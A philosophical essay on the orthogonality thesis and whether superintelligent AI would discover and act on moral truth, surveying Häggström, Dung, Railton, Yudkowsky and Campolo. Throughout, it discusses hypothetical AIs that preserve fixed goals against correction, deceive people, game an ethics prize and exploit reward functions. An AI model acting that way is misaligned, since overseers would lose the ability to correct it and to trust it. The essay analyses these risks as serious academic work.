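Existing superhuman chess programs threaten nobody because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to notice that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that it might win more often by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that a program able to reason about such things could also ask whether winning is worth it. An adult playing chess with a small child can see that the point is for both to enjoy it, and may let the child win.

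Müller and Cannon think that warnings about superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI might escape human control is about general intelligence like our own, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. The orthogonality thesis, they think, is true only of instrumental intelligence, which takes a goal as given. Bostrom's supporters expect a superintelligent Go player to realise that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not to realise that some goals are better than others. Müller and Cannon see no reason why it would realise the first but not the second.

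The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but doubts that it would often change it. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips would judge any other goal, such as protecting ecosystems, by how many paperclips would result from adopting it. If it expects 10²⁰ paperclips from keeping its goal and none from switching, it will keep its goal. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if its future self still has that goal.

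There are exceptions, but they have little to do with moral insight. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to change its final goal to protecting ecosystems. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor comes across. The maximiser agrees because changing its goal will lead to more paperclips, not because it has learned anything about ethics.

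Häggström also explains why the Go player might not think that some goals are better than others. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it won't conclude that it is, because that is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then it is also false that keeping a promise is better than breaking one when both lead to the same number of wins, and the machine's intelligence would lead it to reject that claim too.

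This works only if "better" has no meaning beyond the machine's own goal, which a moral realist denies. If killing everyone is objectively wrong, we might expect a machine that is very good at telling truth from falsehood to notice. Häggström recognises this problem and points out that the machine might accept that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments, or reduces the world's total of pleasure minus suffering, and simply not care. If one of those facts makes killing wrong, the machine knows that fact, though it may not have concluded that killing is wrong.

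Häggström is less convincing in his reply to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why the machine couldn't see that protecting ecosystems is a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that the final goal of a machine that switched would never really have been to make paperclips, but to make paperclips until it found something worthier. But if we can always redescribe the earlier goal in this way, no change of goal could count as evidence against the thesis. Häggström concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

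People do change their goals after reflection, as Müller and Cannon emphasise. Häggström suspects that this is partly because people don't know clearly what they want. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), suggests that a machine's final goal may be more like a human drive to eat or breathe, which people don't revise. A hunger striker can resist the drive to eat because he wants something else more. A machine with only one goal would have no competing motive, so a moral argument that persuades a person might not motivate the machine to act differently.

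### Whether ethics and intelligence develop together

Even if goals and intelligence can vary independently in principle, it might be hard in practice to build a clever machine that is insensitive to ethics. Railton (2020) conjectures in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that there is a "root connection" between responding properly to evidence and responding properly to ethically relevant features, such as harm. If he is right, engineers couldn't easily remove a machine's ethical sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems.

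An infant can't check that her eyes are reliable without using them, so she has to trust them first and correct her mistakes later. Railton argues that she must treat other people the same way, or she would never get the experience she needs to learn whom to trust. He also points out that a shared language survives only because enough speakers use it sincerely and helpfully. Two-year-olds working alone solve problems about as well as chimpanzees, but children spontaneously work together and share what they gain. Railton counts this disposition to cooperate as part of human general intelligence.

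Railton cites brain-imaging research suggesting that moral judgement relies on a network people also use to remember, imagine the future and work out what others are thinking. He adds that psychopaths tend to have trouble with attention and impulse control as well as morality. Manipulative people can do well by exploiting a community, but he says no known human community consists mainly of people who play trust games purely for their own gain. Similarly, self-driving cars would learn to drive safely much faster by sharing their data than by each using its own to get ahead.

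The cars show that cooperation is useful, but an agent can cooperate without caring about others. A thousand copies of the paperclip maximiser could share everything they learned and trust each other completely while caring nothing for anyone else. They could also cooperate with people as long as that produced more paperclips. Armstrong notes that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its purpose. Railton hopes that a superintelligence would see that people are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder", but their value as partners depends on how useful they are to it, which could change.

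Dung replies that Railton is talking about moral abilities, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about goals. This dismisses Railton a little too quickly, because Dung himself says that to undermine the thesis, someone would have to show that an agent needs particular goals to have or learn certain abilities. Railton's conjecture could be developed into such an argument if learning well requires giving weight to other people's interests for their own sake. But his evidence comes mostly from human children, who depend on adults for everything. Railton thinks the benefits of trust apply to agents in general, but a machine that could learn from a library and from copies of itself might not need to care about anyone else.

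Railton is more optimistic about discovery. He thinks an artificial system could respond well to ethically relevant features without human feelings, by modelling what other people want and giving their goals weight for their own sake. Similarly, a program might translate a wistful line of French poetry into good English without feeling nostalgia. If he is right, a moral learner doesn't need human emotions, but it does need a disposition to give other people's goals weight, which the paperclip maximiser lacks.

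### Learning what a paperclip is

The instruction "make as many paperclips as possible" is vague. It leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, which are too small to hold paper. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that if paperclips must have some chance of being useful, a machine can't make them by destroying all the paper and everyone who might use it. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

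Petersen thinks an agent can fill in a vague final goal by making it fit as well as possible with its other goals and beliefs. This is his answer to a problem he traces to Hume, which makes learning a final goal seem impossible. If an agent changes its goal for a reason, that reason depends on some further standard, which must already have been its real final goal. If it changes its goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. When Dickens's Scrooge comes to value warmth and good cheer over money, we could say that he has changed his final goal, or that he always wanted to be happy and now knows better how to be. Petersen thinks there is no sharp line between the two.

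He then argues that a machine that reasons this way will end up doing ethics. To plan coherently, it has to treat its future selves as sharing its goal. But software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and its descendant, or between its past self and its designers. The machine should therefore interpret its goal in light of what its designers wanted, which was presumably paperclips that people could use. Its designers got their goals partly from others, so the machine will have to reconcile the goals of more and more creatures. Petersen thinks reconciling them plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

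He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. That is reasonable for an argument with so many steps, since six independent steps, each 82 per cent likely to be right, would all be right about 30 per cent of the time. But the step from the machine's own goal to everyone else's seems less than 82 per cent likely to be right. Two things can be very different without a sharp line between them, as noon and midnight are. People learn that sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, and they still use contraception. A machine could similarly understand exactly why its designers wanted paperclips without coming to want what they wanted.

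Petersen admits that the argument may not apply to simple goals. If engineers can specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size precisely, the machine might have nothing left to learn about its goal. Even if the argument works, the machine's conclusions will depend on what creatures happen to want. Objective moral truths, as defined here, don't depend on that, so the machine could reconcile everyone's goals perfectly and still be wrong about morality.

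### The argument from moral facts

Peter Singer's career suggests that reasoning can change a person's basic moral views. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Singer on Becoming a Moral Realist*, he started as an anti-realist who wanted to satisfy people's preferences and became a realist who believes that pleasure is what matters. If he and de Lazari-Radek are right that belief in benevolence is a by-product of reasoning, a superintelligence might reach it too. Wolfhart Totschnig argued in 2020 that a general AI may well change its final goal as it comes to understand the world better. These ideas raise the hope that a superintelligence would discover what is right and do it.

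But Singer was a moral philosopher who already cared about the answer, and a final goal that can change need not change for the better. A stronger argument for the same conclusion uses judgement internalism:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would come to know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. Therefore, a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it ought to do.

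Häggström calls a similar set of assumptions the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. To show that the machine would actually do what it ought to do, the argument also needs the assumption that moral motivation would win. A smoker can sincerely want to stop and still light a cigarette. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence must act morally for these reasons has to accept all four assumptions, while someone who thinks the paperclip maximiser is possible needs to reject only one:

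| Assumption | Who can reject it | What the paperclip maximiser might then be like |
|---|---|---|
| There are objective moral truths. | Anti-realists | It has no objective moral truths to discover. |
| A superintelligence would know them. | Moral sceptics, or anyone who thinks that knowing them takes a further faculty, as Bostrom allows | It plans perfectly but doesn't know that killing is wrong. |
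| Sincere moral judgement motivates. | Externalists, who think a person can sincerely judge that she ought to do something and be unmoved | It knows that killing is wrong and doesn't care. |
| Moral motivation would win. | Anyone who thinks stronger desires can override it, as Bostrom also allows | It knows that killing is wrong, cares a little and does it anyway. |

Fewer specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, seem to accept both assumptions than accept either one. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65.35 per cent of these specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 25.88 per cent anti-realism, and 11.40 per cent gave another answer. On the second question, 41.18 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, 44.80 per cent externalism, and 16.74 per cent gave another answer. If views on the two questions were independent,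 about 27 per cent would accept both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

Many internalists also make only the weaker claim that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not meet either condition.

There are also possibilities between a machine that can keep any goal and one that must become moral. Häggström credits Armstrong with picturing a machine's goal as a point that moves as the machine revises it. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only at the goal that morality prescribes if the Tall Order is true. There might instead be a few resting places, and the one a machine reached would depend on its starting goal. Two superintelligences could then reflect for a very long time and still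 disagree.

A superintelligence that acted on the moral truth might not be safe for people, either. If the only moral goal is to maximise pleasure, the superintelligence might have strong moral reasons to turn all matter, including human beings, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström describes a compromise that Bostrom proposed in 2014, in which people would keep the Milky Way and give up nearly everything else.

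### The professor who doesn't care

Dung accepts the strong form of internalism for the sake of argument and still thinks the paperclip maximiser is possible. His reply depends on the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well but is unmoved by it. An example would be a professor who argues brilliantly that people ought to give to famine relief and advises her students well, but has no inclination to give anything herself.

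A strong internalist has to say that the professor doesn't sincerely judge that she ought to give. On one account, she uses "ought" to mean something like "what people call obligatory". On another, she doesn't fully grasp moral concepts. But strong internalists don't usually deny that someone could talk and behave exactly as she does.

Strong internalism also allows for a machine that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine's statement isn't a sincere moral judgement. "This is not comforting," Dung writes. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it doesn't predict that an intelligent machine will make any.

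A defender of the argument from moral facts could reply that a superintelligence would know the moral truths, and that knowing them involves judging them sincerely. To resist this, Dung has to deny that superintelligence guarantees moral knowledge in that sense. He has a reason to deny it, because on the internalist accounts he considers, amoralists fail to make sincere moral judgements because they lack the right motivation, regardless of their intelligence.

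If strong internalism is true, discovering what is right takes more than general intelligence, but perhaps only because of how internalists use the word "judgement". Suppose that bear-baiting is objectively wrong, and that the machine, in sixteenth-century London, listed it as wrong when everyone around it approved of it. The machine couldn't have been reporting what people called wrong. If its list was reliably right in such cases, people could learn moral truths from it, whether or not the machine had made any sincere judgements. A strong internalist who thinks that no unmotivated machine could produce such a list needs a separate argument that learning moral truths requires motivation.

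### Goals that engineers supply

Dung's positive argument for the orthogonality thesis draws on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to get more of them. Engineers choose what to reward separately from the learning method, so they can use the same method to train one system to win a game and another to lose it. When they choose badly, the system can still become very good at getting rewards. In some video games, it learns to move in circles forever because that keeps earning points. Dung takes this as evidence that what a system pursues is largely independent of how well it pursues it.

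He recognises limits to this evidence. If rewards are too rare, the system won't learn. Systems trained in other ways may not have goals in the same sense. It is also unknown whether engineers could train all the abilities a superintelligence needs using whatever reward they chose. If they couldn't, those abilities would limit its goals to some extent.

Dung also assumes that the rewards determine the system's final goal, which isn't certain. A dog that gets a biscuit for each trick may come to enjoy the tricks for their own sake. A machine could likewise end up wanting something its engineers never rewarded. This makes its goals harder to predict, but gives no reason to think they would be good.

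### Would it know that killing is wrong?

The orthogonality thesis would be true whether the paperclip maximiser knew every moral truth or none. So even someone who is certain that such a machine is possible can believe that general intelligence is enough to discover what is right. The claim that a superintelligence would know moral truths and the claim that it would act on them need separate support.

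It would also be hard to find out how much the machine could discover about morality, because it would have little reason to look. It would have reason to learn what people believe about right and wrong, so that it could predict and deceive them. But it would have no reason to investigate whether those beliefs were correct unless it expected the answer to help it make paperclips.

Suppose a foundation offered the machine a million paperclips for the correct theory of ethics. Its best strategy would be to write whatever the judges were most likely to accept. To win a prize for proving a theorem, it would need a real proof, because mathematicians could check each step. But judges of ethical theories might choose a persuasive mistake over the correct theory. An experimenter testing whether general intelligence is enough would therefore do better with a machine built to seek the correct answer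 for its own sake.

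## Designs for a machine that would look for moral truth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, and Michele Campolo, an independent researcher with a degree in mathematics, have each sketched but not built a machine that would try to find out what is right. Anyone who designs such a machine has to decide what it starts with, and anything it needs beyond skill at learning and planning is extra structure.

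### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence would understand what is right better than any human and would therefore do it, so its designers didn't need to give it any values. He recalled his argument in essays from 2008. If life has no meaning, he had reasoned, nothing a superintelligence does will matter, so we can ignore that possibility. If life does have a meaning, a superintelligence will find it and act on it. The second case depends on the assumption that anything clever enough to discover what is right will be moved to do it, which the paperclip maximiser calls into question.

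In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) no longer relied on that assumption. He uses "Friendly" for an AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them. If someone asked an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, it might turn the solar system into computers to work on it. Any human can see that this would be unfriendly, but only by using what he calls "internal cognitive complexity". He hopes engineers can build an AI that fully understands this complexity.

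The design allows for objective morality without assuming that it exists. When people argue about morality, they appeal to standards they treat as applying to everyone. Yudkowsky says these standards might be traits that all humans share, characteristics of minds in general, "or even a genuine, external objective morality", and that his point holds whichever they are. He also lists discovering objective morality as one event that could cause a "philosophical crisis", in which an AI stops trusting almost everything its programmers taught it.

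An AI that treats its goals as correct by definition will resist correction, as the paperclip maximiser would. In one imagined conversation, a programmer tells an AI to love its mummy and daddy, and it decides to fill the universe with copies of the programmer and refuses to let him change its goal. Yudkowsky wants the AI to treat each goal as a hypothesis about something outside itself, and to treat what the programmers say as evidence about that thing. Changing what the programmers say wouldn't change the thing itself, just as heating a thermometer doesn't give the patient a fever.

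This gives the AI a reason to inquire, which the paperclip maximiser lacked. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI doesn't know which of two goals is right. It has a 50 per cent chance of choosing correctly if it guesses and a 90 per cent chance if it asks the programmers. Whichever goal is right, the AI is more likely to achieve it by asking.

But the AI's conclusions can only be as good as its evidence. In another example, the AI starts out 90 per cent sure that an action is Friendly. Out of 100,000 possible cases, the action is Friendly and the programmer approves of it in 72,000, and it is unfriendly but she approves of it by mistake in 100. If she approves, the AI's confidence rises to 72,000 out of 72,100, or 99.86 per cent. If the programmers were sixteenth-century Londoners and the AI asked them about bear-baiting, the same calculation would make it almost certain that bear-baiting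 is fine. The AI's first estimate of the programmers' reliability also comes from the programmers, and Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can remove this circularity.

He tries to reduce the problem by teaching the AI the causes of people's judgements, which he calls shapers. One shaper is the expectation that people who treat someone differently should be able to point to a relevant difference. Most people would reject a proposal to give half as much weight to the wishes of anyone whose surname starts with P, because the first letter of a surname is not a relevant difference. An AI that had learned this shaper could reject the proposal even if no one had mentioned surnames when teaching it.

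Shapers also allow the AI to correct its teachers. Suppose a programmer believes in sparing creatures needless pain but approves of bear-baiting because she thinks bears can't feel pain. The AI can keep her principle, correct her mistake about bears and conclude that she is wrong to approve. This works only when the error is factual. A programmer who knows that the bear is in agony and thinks its agony doesn't matter has made no factual mistake about bears, so the AI would have to find some other fault in her reasoning.

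Yudkowsky says that, ideally, AIs built by different teams would all end up with the same morality. He doesn't expect intelligence alone to achieve this. He thinks an AI must start with "some amount of correct Friendliness content" to find that morality, just as a self-improving program needs some working code to begin with. It should start with the beliefs that altruism is good and that rationalisation, the habit of inventing reasons for what one already wants to believe, is bad. "It shouldn't even matter where this belief comes from, so long as it's there," he writes. The AI would also need high intelligence, and he wouldn't be surprised if a young AI's philosophical guesses were useless.

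A belief that altruism is good is clearly a lot of extra structure. Anna and Ben, the two perfect reasoners with headaches, disagreed about whether a stranger's pain matters, and Yudkowsky's AI would start out agreeing with Anna that it does. The AI might work out the details of altruism better than any philosopher, but if it concluded that altruism is right, this would be weak evidence that intelligence leads to that conclusion.

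In 2008 Yudkowsky rejected his early view more completely. He argued in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that no argument could persuade every possible mind, because for any mind an argument persuades, there could be another that responds differently. In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* he imagined a species that cares only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. Without realising it, its members count a heap as correct when the number of pebbles is prime. They might expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to want correct heaps too. A machine could easily discover which heaps are correct, because whether a number is prime is objective, but it would have no reason to build them.

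The pebble story is about caring, and it is compatible with the view that general intelligence is enough to discover moral truth. The machine still has to learn that "correct" means "prime", which it can do by studying the species. But if someone asked it to find out which heaps are really correct, regardless of what anyone thinks, it would have no starting point.

### An artificial scientist

Campolo introduces his research by imagining that you live in 1500, most people around you approve of witch hunts, and you want to build an AI that can tell you the hunts are a terrible idea and explain why. Such an AI couldn't just report what people believe.

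But an AI could solve much of this puzzle without any moral insight. People hunted witches partly because they thought witches ruined crops and killed children by magic. A good scientist could show that the accused had done neither. Bear-baiting would be a harder test, because the spectators already knew what was happening to the bear.

In 2021 Campolo proposed an experiment to test whether people can learn what is right by observing the physical world, as they learn chemistry. Engineers would build what he calls Scientist AI, an artificial researcher that uses the scientific method to develop accurate theories of the world. It could be free of emotion and human biases. After it had studied the world, people would examine what it had learned. If they found something like "pain is bad" or "well-being is intrinsically valuable", this would support the view that moral facts can be observed.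 If they found no moral claims, or only a summary of what humans prefer, the view would lose credibility.

Researchers could repeat this experiment with different machines, which they can't do with human history. But a positive result would be weak evidence if the machine had learned from people. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that it would conclude "pain is bad" if moral facts are observable, and a 50 per cent chance that it would pick up the same sentence from human writing if they aren't. The result would then raise the odds that moral facts are observable by a factor of only 1.2. If the machine had never been exposed to human moral opinions, the chances might be 30 per cent and 1 per cent, and the same result would raise the odds by a factor of 30.

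The machine's claims would also be hard to interpret. A biologist who had never heard of ethics might write that pain is bad for an animal, meaning only that it signals damage and that the animal tries to escape it. A similar claim by the machine would count as a moral discovery only if it implied that even someone who doesn't feel the pain has a reason to prevent it. A negative result would not prove that there is no moral truth, since a machine without feelings might have missed it.

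Campolo also imagines a version that would act on what it learned. It would begin with a drive to gather knowledge, have several goals that might conflict, and be able to give itself new ones. He admits it would be hard to define "act according to what you believe is important" without slipping in particular values.

### Agents that can change what they value

Engineers usually train an AI to score highly on a measure they have chosen. Campolo argues that even if the measure rewards good behaviour, the AI acts on its designers' understanding of good and bad, not on its own. In 2023 he described a "free agent", which can revise the measure. It is free only in its thinking, and its designers could limit its actions to answering yes or no.

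A free agent has a map of the situations it might be in and the actions that lead from one to another. Each situation has a number, and the agent tends to move towards situations with higher numbers. It also has a mental workspace where it can combine and compare information, as people do in mental arithmetic. It learns to reason because reasoning helps it reach the situations it values. It can then use reasoning to change the numbers.

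Suppose a delivery robot starts by assigning a value of 10 to delivering a parcel on time and 0 to helping someone who has fallen in the road. It notices that it drives past people because of numbers its designers happened to choose, and it wonders whether other numbers would be better. Campolo thinks moral thinking starts with questions like this. But to raise the value of helping to 20, the robot needs a way to get from "this person is in pain" to a higher number. If its designers supply a rule for this, they have built a value into it. If it judges possible rules by its present numbers, it will reject any rule that makes its parcels late. Campolo left this step open and later wrote that his model leaves many details underspecified.

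Campolo suggests giving free agents different starting values, putting them in different environments and seeing how far they agree. If robots that began by caring about parcels, chess and gardening all came to value the relief of pain, and none of them had learned this from people or from one another, their agreement would be much better evidence of moral truth than agreement among humans. He expects some agreement but doesn't claim to know how much. He also thinks the environment matters, because an agent in a very simple world would gain nothing by reasoning and might never learn to do it.

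### Adding up the forces

In a 2026 model, Campolo explains more clearly how reasoning might come to control what an agent does. The model starts with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a wanton, a creature that acts on its desires without caring which ones it acts on. Frankfurt thought that all very young children are wantons.

Several forces act on the wanton, such as hunger, habit and emotion. Each force pushes it towards the available actions with different strengths, so we can write the force as a list of numbers, or vector. The wanton adds the vectors and takes the action with the highest total. One of the forces is its sense of what is worth doing, which its reasoning can change. Suppose that a hungry wanton is eating when it sees an injured stranger:

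| Force | Keep eating | Help the stranger | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Habit | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sympathy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| What seems worth doing, before reflection | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total before reflection** | **8** | **5** | **2** |
| What seems worth doing, after reflection | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| **Total after reflection** | **8** | **10** | **2** |

The wanton keeps eating until it thinks about what the stranger's injury means. Helping then seems more worthwhile than eating, so it helps. Its reasoning is the main cause of this action, because without that reasoning it would have kept eating, whereas it would still have helped without hunger, habit or sympathy.

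The next day it is hungrier, and hunger pushes it towards eating with a strength of 10. Eating now scores 12 and helping still scores 10, so it eats, even though helping seems more worthwhile. Campolo expects a creature that can reason about itself to notice conflicts like this and to prefer to be guided by reliable reasoning. It is then no longer a wanton, because it cares about which force moves it. If it could train itself to halve the force of hunger, eating would score 7 and it would help.

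The model would work equally well if reflection had led the wanton to value something else. If it had concluded that resting was worth 9 and helping was worth nothing, resting would score 11, eating 8 and helping 1, so the wanton would rest instead of helping the injured stranger. Campolo assumes that agents who know enough and reason for long enough will agree that reducing suffering and promoting well-being are among the things most worth doing. The model shows how an agent might come to act on that conclusion but not how it would reach it. Campolo suggests that designers could direct an agent's attention to the right questions if it didn't stay on them, which would be another form of extra structure.

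### Does knowledge make a conscious agent moral?

Campolo had argued for that assumption in 2025. He claimed that for any conscious agent, there is some knowledge that would make it act morally. By knowledge he means what an agent gets from experience and from reasoning about experience, so it includes knowing what pain feels like. He doesn't set a high standard for acting morally. The agent must give roughly impartial weight to others' experiences, mainly by avoiding what almost everyone would recognise as very bad, and it must do so because its own reasoning tells it that this matters. A four-year-old who behaves well only because she can't bear to upset her parents doesn't qualify. The argument has six main steps:

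1. A conscious agent has experiences with valence, pleasant or unpleasant, and these guide what it learns to do.
2. True beliefs usually help it get what it wants, so it learns which ways of forming beliefs are reliable and acts on the beliefs they give it.
3. It knows from its own experience what suffering is like.
4. Through theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, it knows that others can suffer in a similar way.
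5. Suffering seems to it to matter more than other things, whoever is suffering.
6. It acts on what seems to matter most, so it acts morally.

Campolo illustrates the second step with a caveman who needs a hard stone for a tool. He throws two stones at his cave wall and keeps the one that doesn't break. If he used a bad method, he would get broken tools and could learn to do better. It is less clear what would correct a bad method of deciding what matters. An agent that ignores strangers' pain may never suffer for it, so learning from its own rewards won't necessarily improve its views about strangers.

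The fifth step is the most doubtful. To support it, Campolo asks readers to imagine a button that will spare them great suffering in the near future. Most would press it, and they would do so because they had thought about the suffering, not because they had felt it. He then asks them to imagine that the button will spare a stranger instead, and that they will feel no guilt if they leave it alone and no satisfaction if they press it. He hopes they would still press it, and he suggests that their reasoning would be much the same in both cases.

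This is the button that embarrassed Ben. Pressing it requires no sacrifice, so even someone who cared only slightly about strangers' pain would press it. The thought experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that suffering seems equally important whoever feels it.

People who imagine the button also bring their own upbringing and sympathies. Even when the story leaves out guilt and satisfaction, they keep the habits of concern that a lifetime of such feelings has produced. Someone who knows from experience how bad another person's pain feels can infer that the other person wants it to stop. But to conclude that she has a reason to stop it, she needs the premise that pain matters whoever has it, which neither Ben nor the ideally coherent Caligula accepts.

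Campolo replies to this kind of objection by pointing out that no cruel person has anything like complete knowledge. He asks what the most immoral person imaginable would do after a week of living through the worst experiences humans have ever had. That person might well be kinder afterwards, but we couldn't tell whether he had learned a moral truth or developed a new horror of pain, just as a bad accident can leave someone afraid of cars. He might also become more determined to protect himself, however much it harmed others.

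The simplest form of the argument is that nobody who knew everything about valence could think a world full of happy people is worse than one where everyone is always depressed. This is very plausible, but Ben could agree that the happy world is better for the people in it and still see no reason to give up his painkiller.

### A small chance that something matters

Some rational agents might conclude that nothing matters. Campolo argues that such an agent should still act morally if it admits that it might be wrong, because it loses nothing by relieving suffering if nothing matters and achieves something important if suffering does matter. Even a very small chance that suffering matters should therefore decide what the agent does. Campolo compares this argument to one by the philosopher Michael Huemer.

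Suppose an agent is 99.4 per cent sure that nothing matters and gives a 0.6 per cent chance to the view that suffering is bad. Pressing the button has a value of 1,000 if that view is true and 0 if nothing matters, so its expected value is 0.994 × 0 + 0.006 × 1,000 = 6. Not pressing it has an expected value of 0, so the agent should press it.

The calculation leaves out any hypothesis on which pressing the button would be bad. Some religious traditions have taught that suffering purifies the soul. If an agent takes this seriously, it might reason as follows:

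| Hypothesis | Probability | Value of pressing the button | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing matters | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Suffering is bad | 0.6% | 1,000 | 6 |
| Suffering is good for the soul | 0.4% | −1,000 | −4 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **2** |

The agent still presses the button, but only because it finds the first view of suffering slightly more likely than the second. If it gave each view a 0.5 per cent chance, the total would be 0 and it would have no reason to prefer pressing the button to leaving it alone. If the probabilities stayed at 0.6 and 0.4 per cent but a purified soul were worth twice as much as relief from pain, the total would be 6 − 8 = −2, and the agent should let the stranger suffer.

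*Creating Friendly AI* already noted this condition. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that controls traffic and sees only a 1 per cent chance that a certain car should move. He says that is enough for the AI to move the car, unless there is an equal and opposite factor, such as a 1 per cent chance that the car should stay put.

Campolo thinks the opposite hypotheses are less credible because most philosophies and religions treat some experiences as bad and others as good. He points out that divine punishment would make no sense otherwise. This is a fair reason to favour the view that suffering is bad, but it relies on what humans have believed. If evolution explains why we hate pain, it may also explain why our philosophies and religions condemn it. A machine that had never learned of those traditions would have to rely on its own experience of pain, so the argument would again depend on the doubtful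 fifth step.

The argument also assumes that the agent decides what to do by asking what really matters. A woman who thinks that nothing matters can still want a cup of tea and make one. The paperclip maximiser might likewise be convinced that nothing matters objectively and keep making paperclips because that is its goal. A small chance that suffering is bad would change its behaviour only if it already wanted to do whatever matters. An agent with that desire could reasonably accept the wager. The wager doesn't make it more likely that suffering is bad, but it would give the agent a good reason to try to find out.

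### Whether the machine must feel

The artificial scientist proposed in 2021 would look for moral facts but would not necessarily have emotions. By 2023, Campolo suspected that we might never have formed the ideas of good and bad if none of our experiences had felt good or bad. His 2025 argument starts from an agent that can feel, but he asks whether a mind that knew a great deal about valence would need to experience it, and he leaves the question open. If some set of properties makes conscious agents become moral as they learn, unconscious machines might have those properties too.

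*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that moral powers do not require sentience, the capacity to feel. A good test is whether sentience is needed for the two powers that John Rawls thought people need to take part in a just society. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand, apply and act on fair terms of cooperation. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of what is good.

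Suppose a machine shares out water among farms during a drought. It works out terms that every farmer could accept, and sticks to them when a rich farmer offers it more computing power for an extra share. It first aims for the largest harvest, but gives up this aim when it learns that some families have nothing to drink. The machine seems to have both of Rawls's powers, and nothing in the description implies that it feels anything.

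It is harder to explain how the machine would know that thirst is bad. It could learn a lot from testimony, as a doctor who has never had malaria learns from patients what the fever is like. People born unable to feel physical pain can still learn from others which injuries hurt. But they have felt thirst, fear and sadness, so they have some idea of what it is for an experience to be bad, while the machine would have only the farmers' testimony.

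That may be enough. If the farmers know that thirst is bad because they have felt it, they can pass this knowledge on, as a witness can tell a jury what she saw. Somebody would need to have felt thirst before anyone could discover that it is bad, but not every reasoner would. The machine would have to take the farmers' word that thirst is bad, and not only that they dislike it, so it would need some reason to trust them on moral questions. It would also inherit their mistakes. If they all thought that their animals' thirst didn't matter, the machine could challenge them only by reasoning about how animals resemble people, and it couldn't check its conclusion against its own experience.

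Campolo's fifth step also looks weaker when we consider unconscious machines. An AI can learn from rewards and penalties without feeling them, because a penalty may be just a number that makes an action less likely. If one such machine discovered that another was receiving penalties of −10, it is hard to see why this would seem important to it. If learning about another's pain does move conscious agents, that is probably partly because of how pain feels.

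The most direct test would be to build two machines that differ only in whether they can suffer and see whether both reach the same moral conclusions. Even if engineers knew how to do this, it would be hard to justify. Campolo notes that people might not want to build conscious AI for fear of creating new forms of suffering, and if suffering is bad, the experiment would harm the machine that can suffer.

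The table below compares what the designs assume. "Open goals" means that the machine can revise what it ultimately pursues.

| Design | Initial drives or values | Valence | Theory of mind | Open goals | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's view in the late 1990s | None in particular | Not required | Not required | Yes: it adopts whatever is right | Not required |
| Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, 2001 | Belief that altruism is good and rationalisation is bad | Not the source of its moral evidence | Yes, to learn why people judge as they do | Yes: its goals are hypotheses | Yes, especially what its programmers say |
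| Campolo's Scientist AI, 2021 | A drive to gather knowledge | Not required | Needed to study conscious beings | Only in the version that acts | Weakens the test if it includes moral opinions |
| Campolo's free agent, 2023 | Starting values that its designer chooses | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Optional, for instance as an education in ethics |
| Campolo's conscious agent, 2025 | Seeking what feels good and avoiding what feels bad | Yes, though he thinks other agents might manage without it | Yes | Yes | Not required in principle |
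| Campolo's reflective wanton, 2026 | Several forces, including a sense of what is worth doing | Not specified | Needed to recognise others' suffering | Yes | Expected in practice |

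## Language models that learn moral judgement from text

A large language model learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of human writing. It learns about theft the same way it learns about chemistry or cooking, and its designers don't give it a moral sense or a list of duties. In that respect it resembles the domain-general learner that Nichols and Railton think a child could be.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns only to predict text. Suppose the text reads "He found her purse and kept the money, and when his mother heard about it she was". A model that predicts "ashamed" rather than "delighted" has learned something about which acts people condemn. With enough text, it can also learn what reasons people give and who disagrees with them. But the model has to predict both a slaveholder's letters and an abolitionist's, and pretraining favours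 one side of a moral argument only to the extent that it appears more often in the text.

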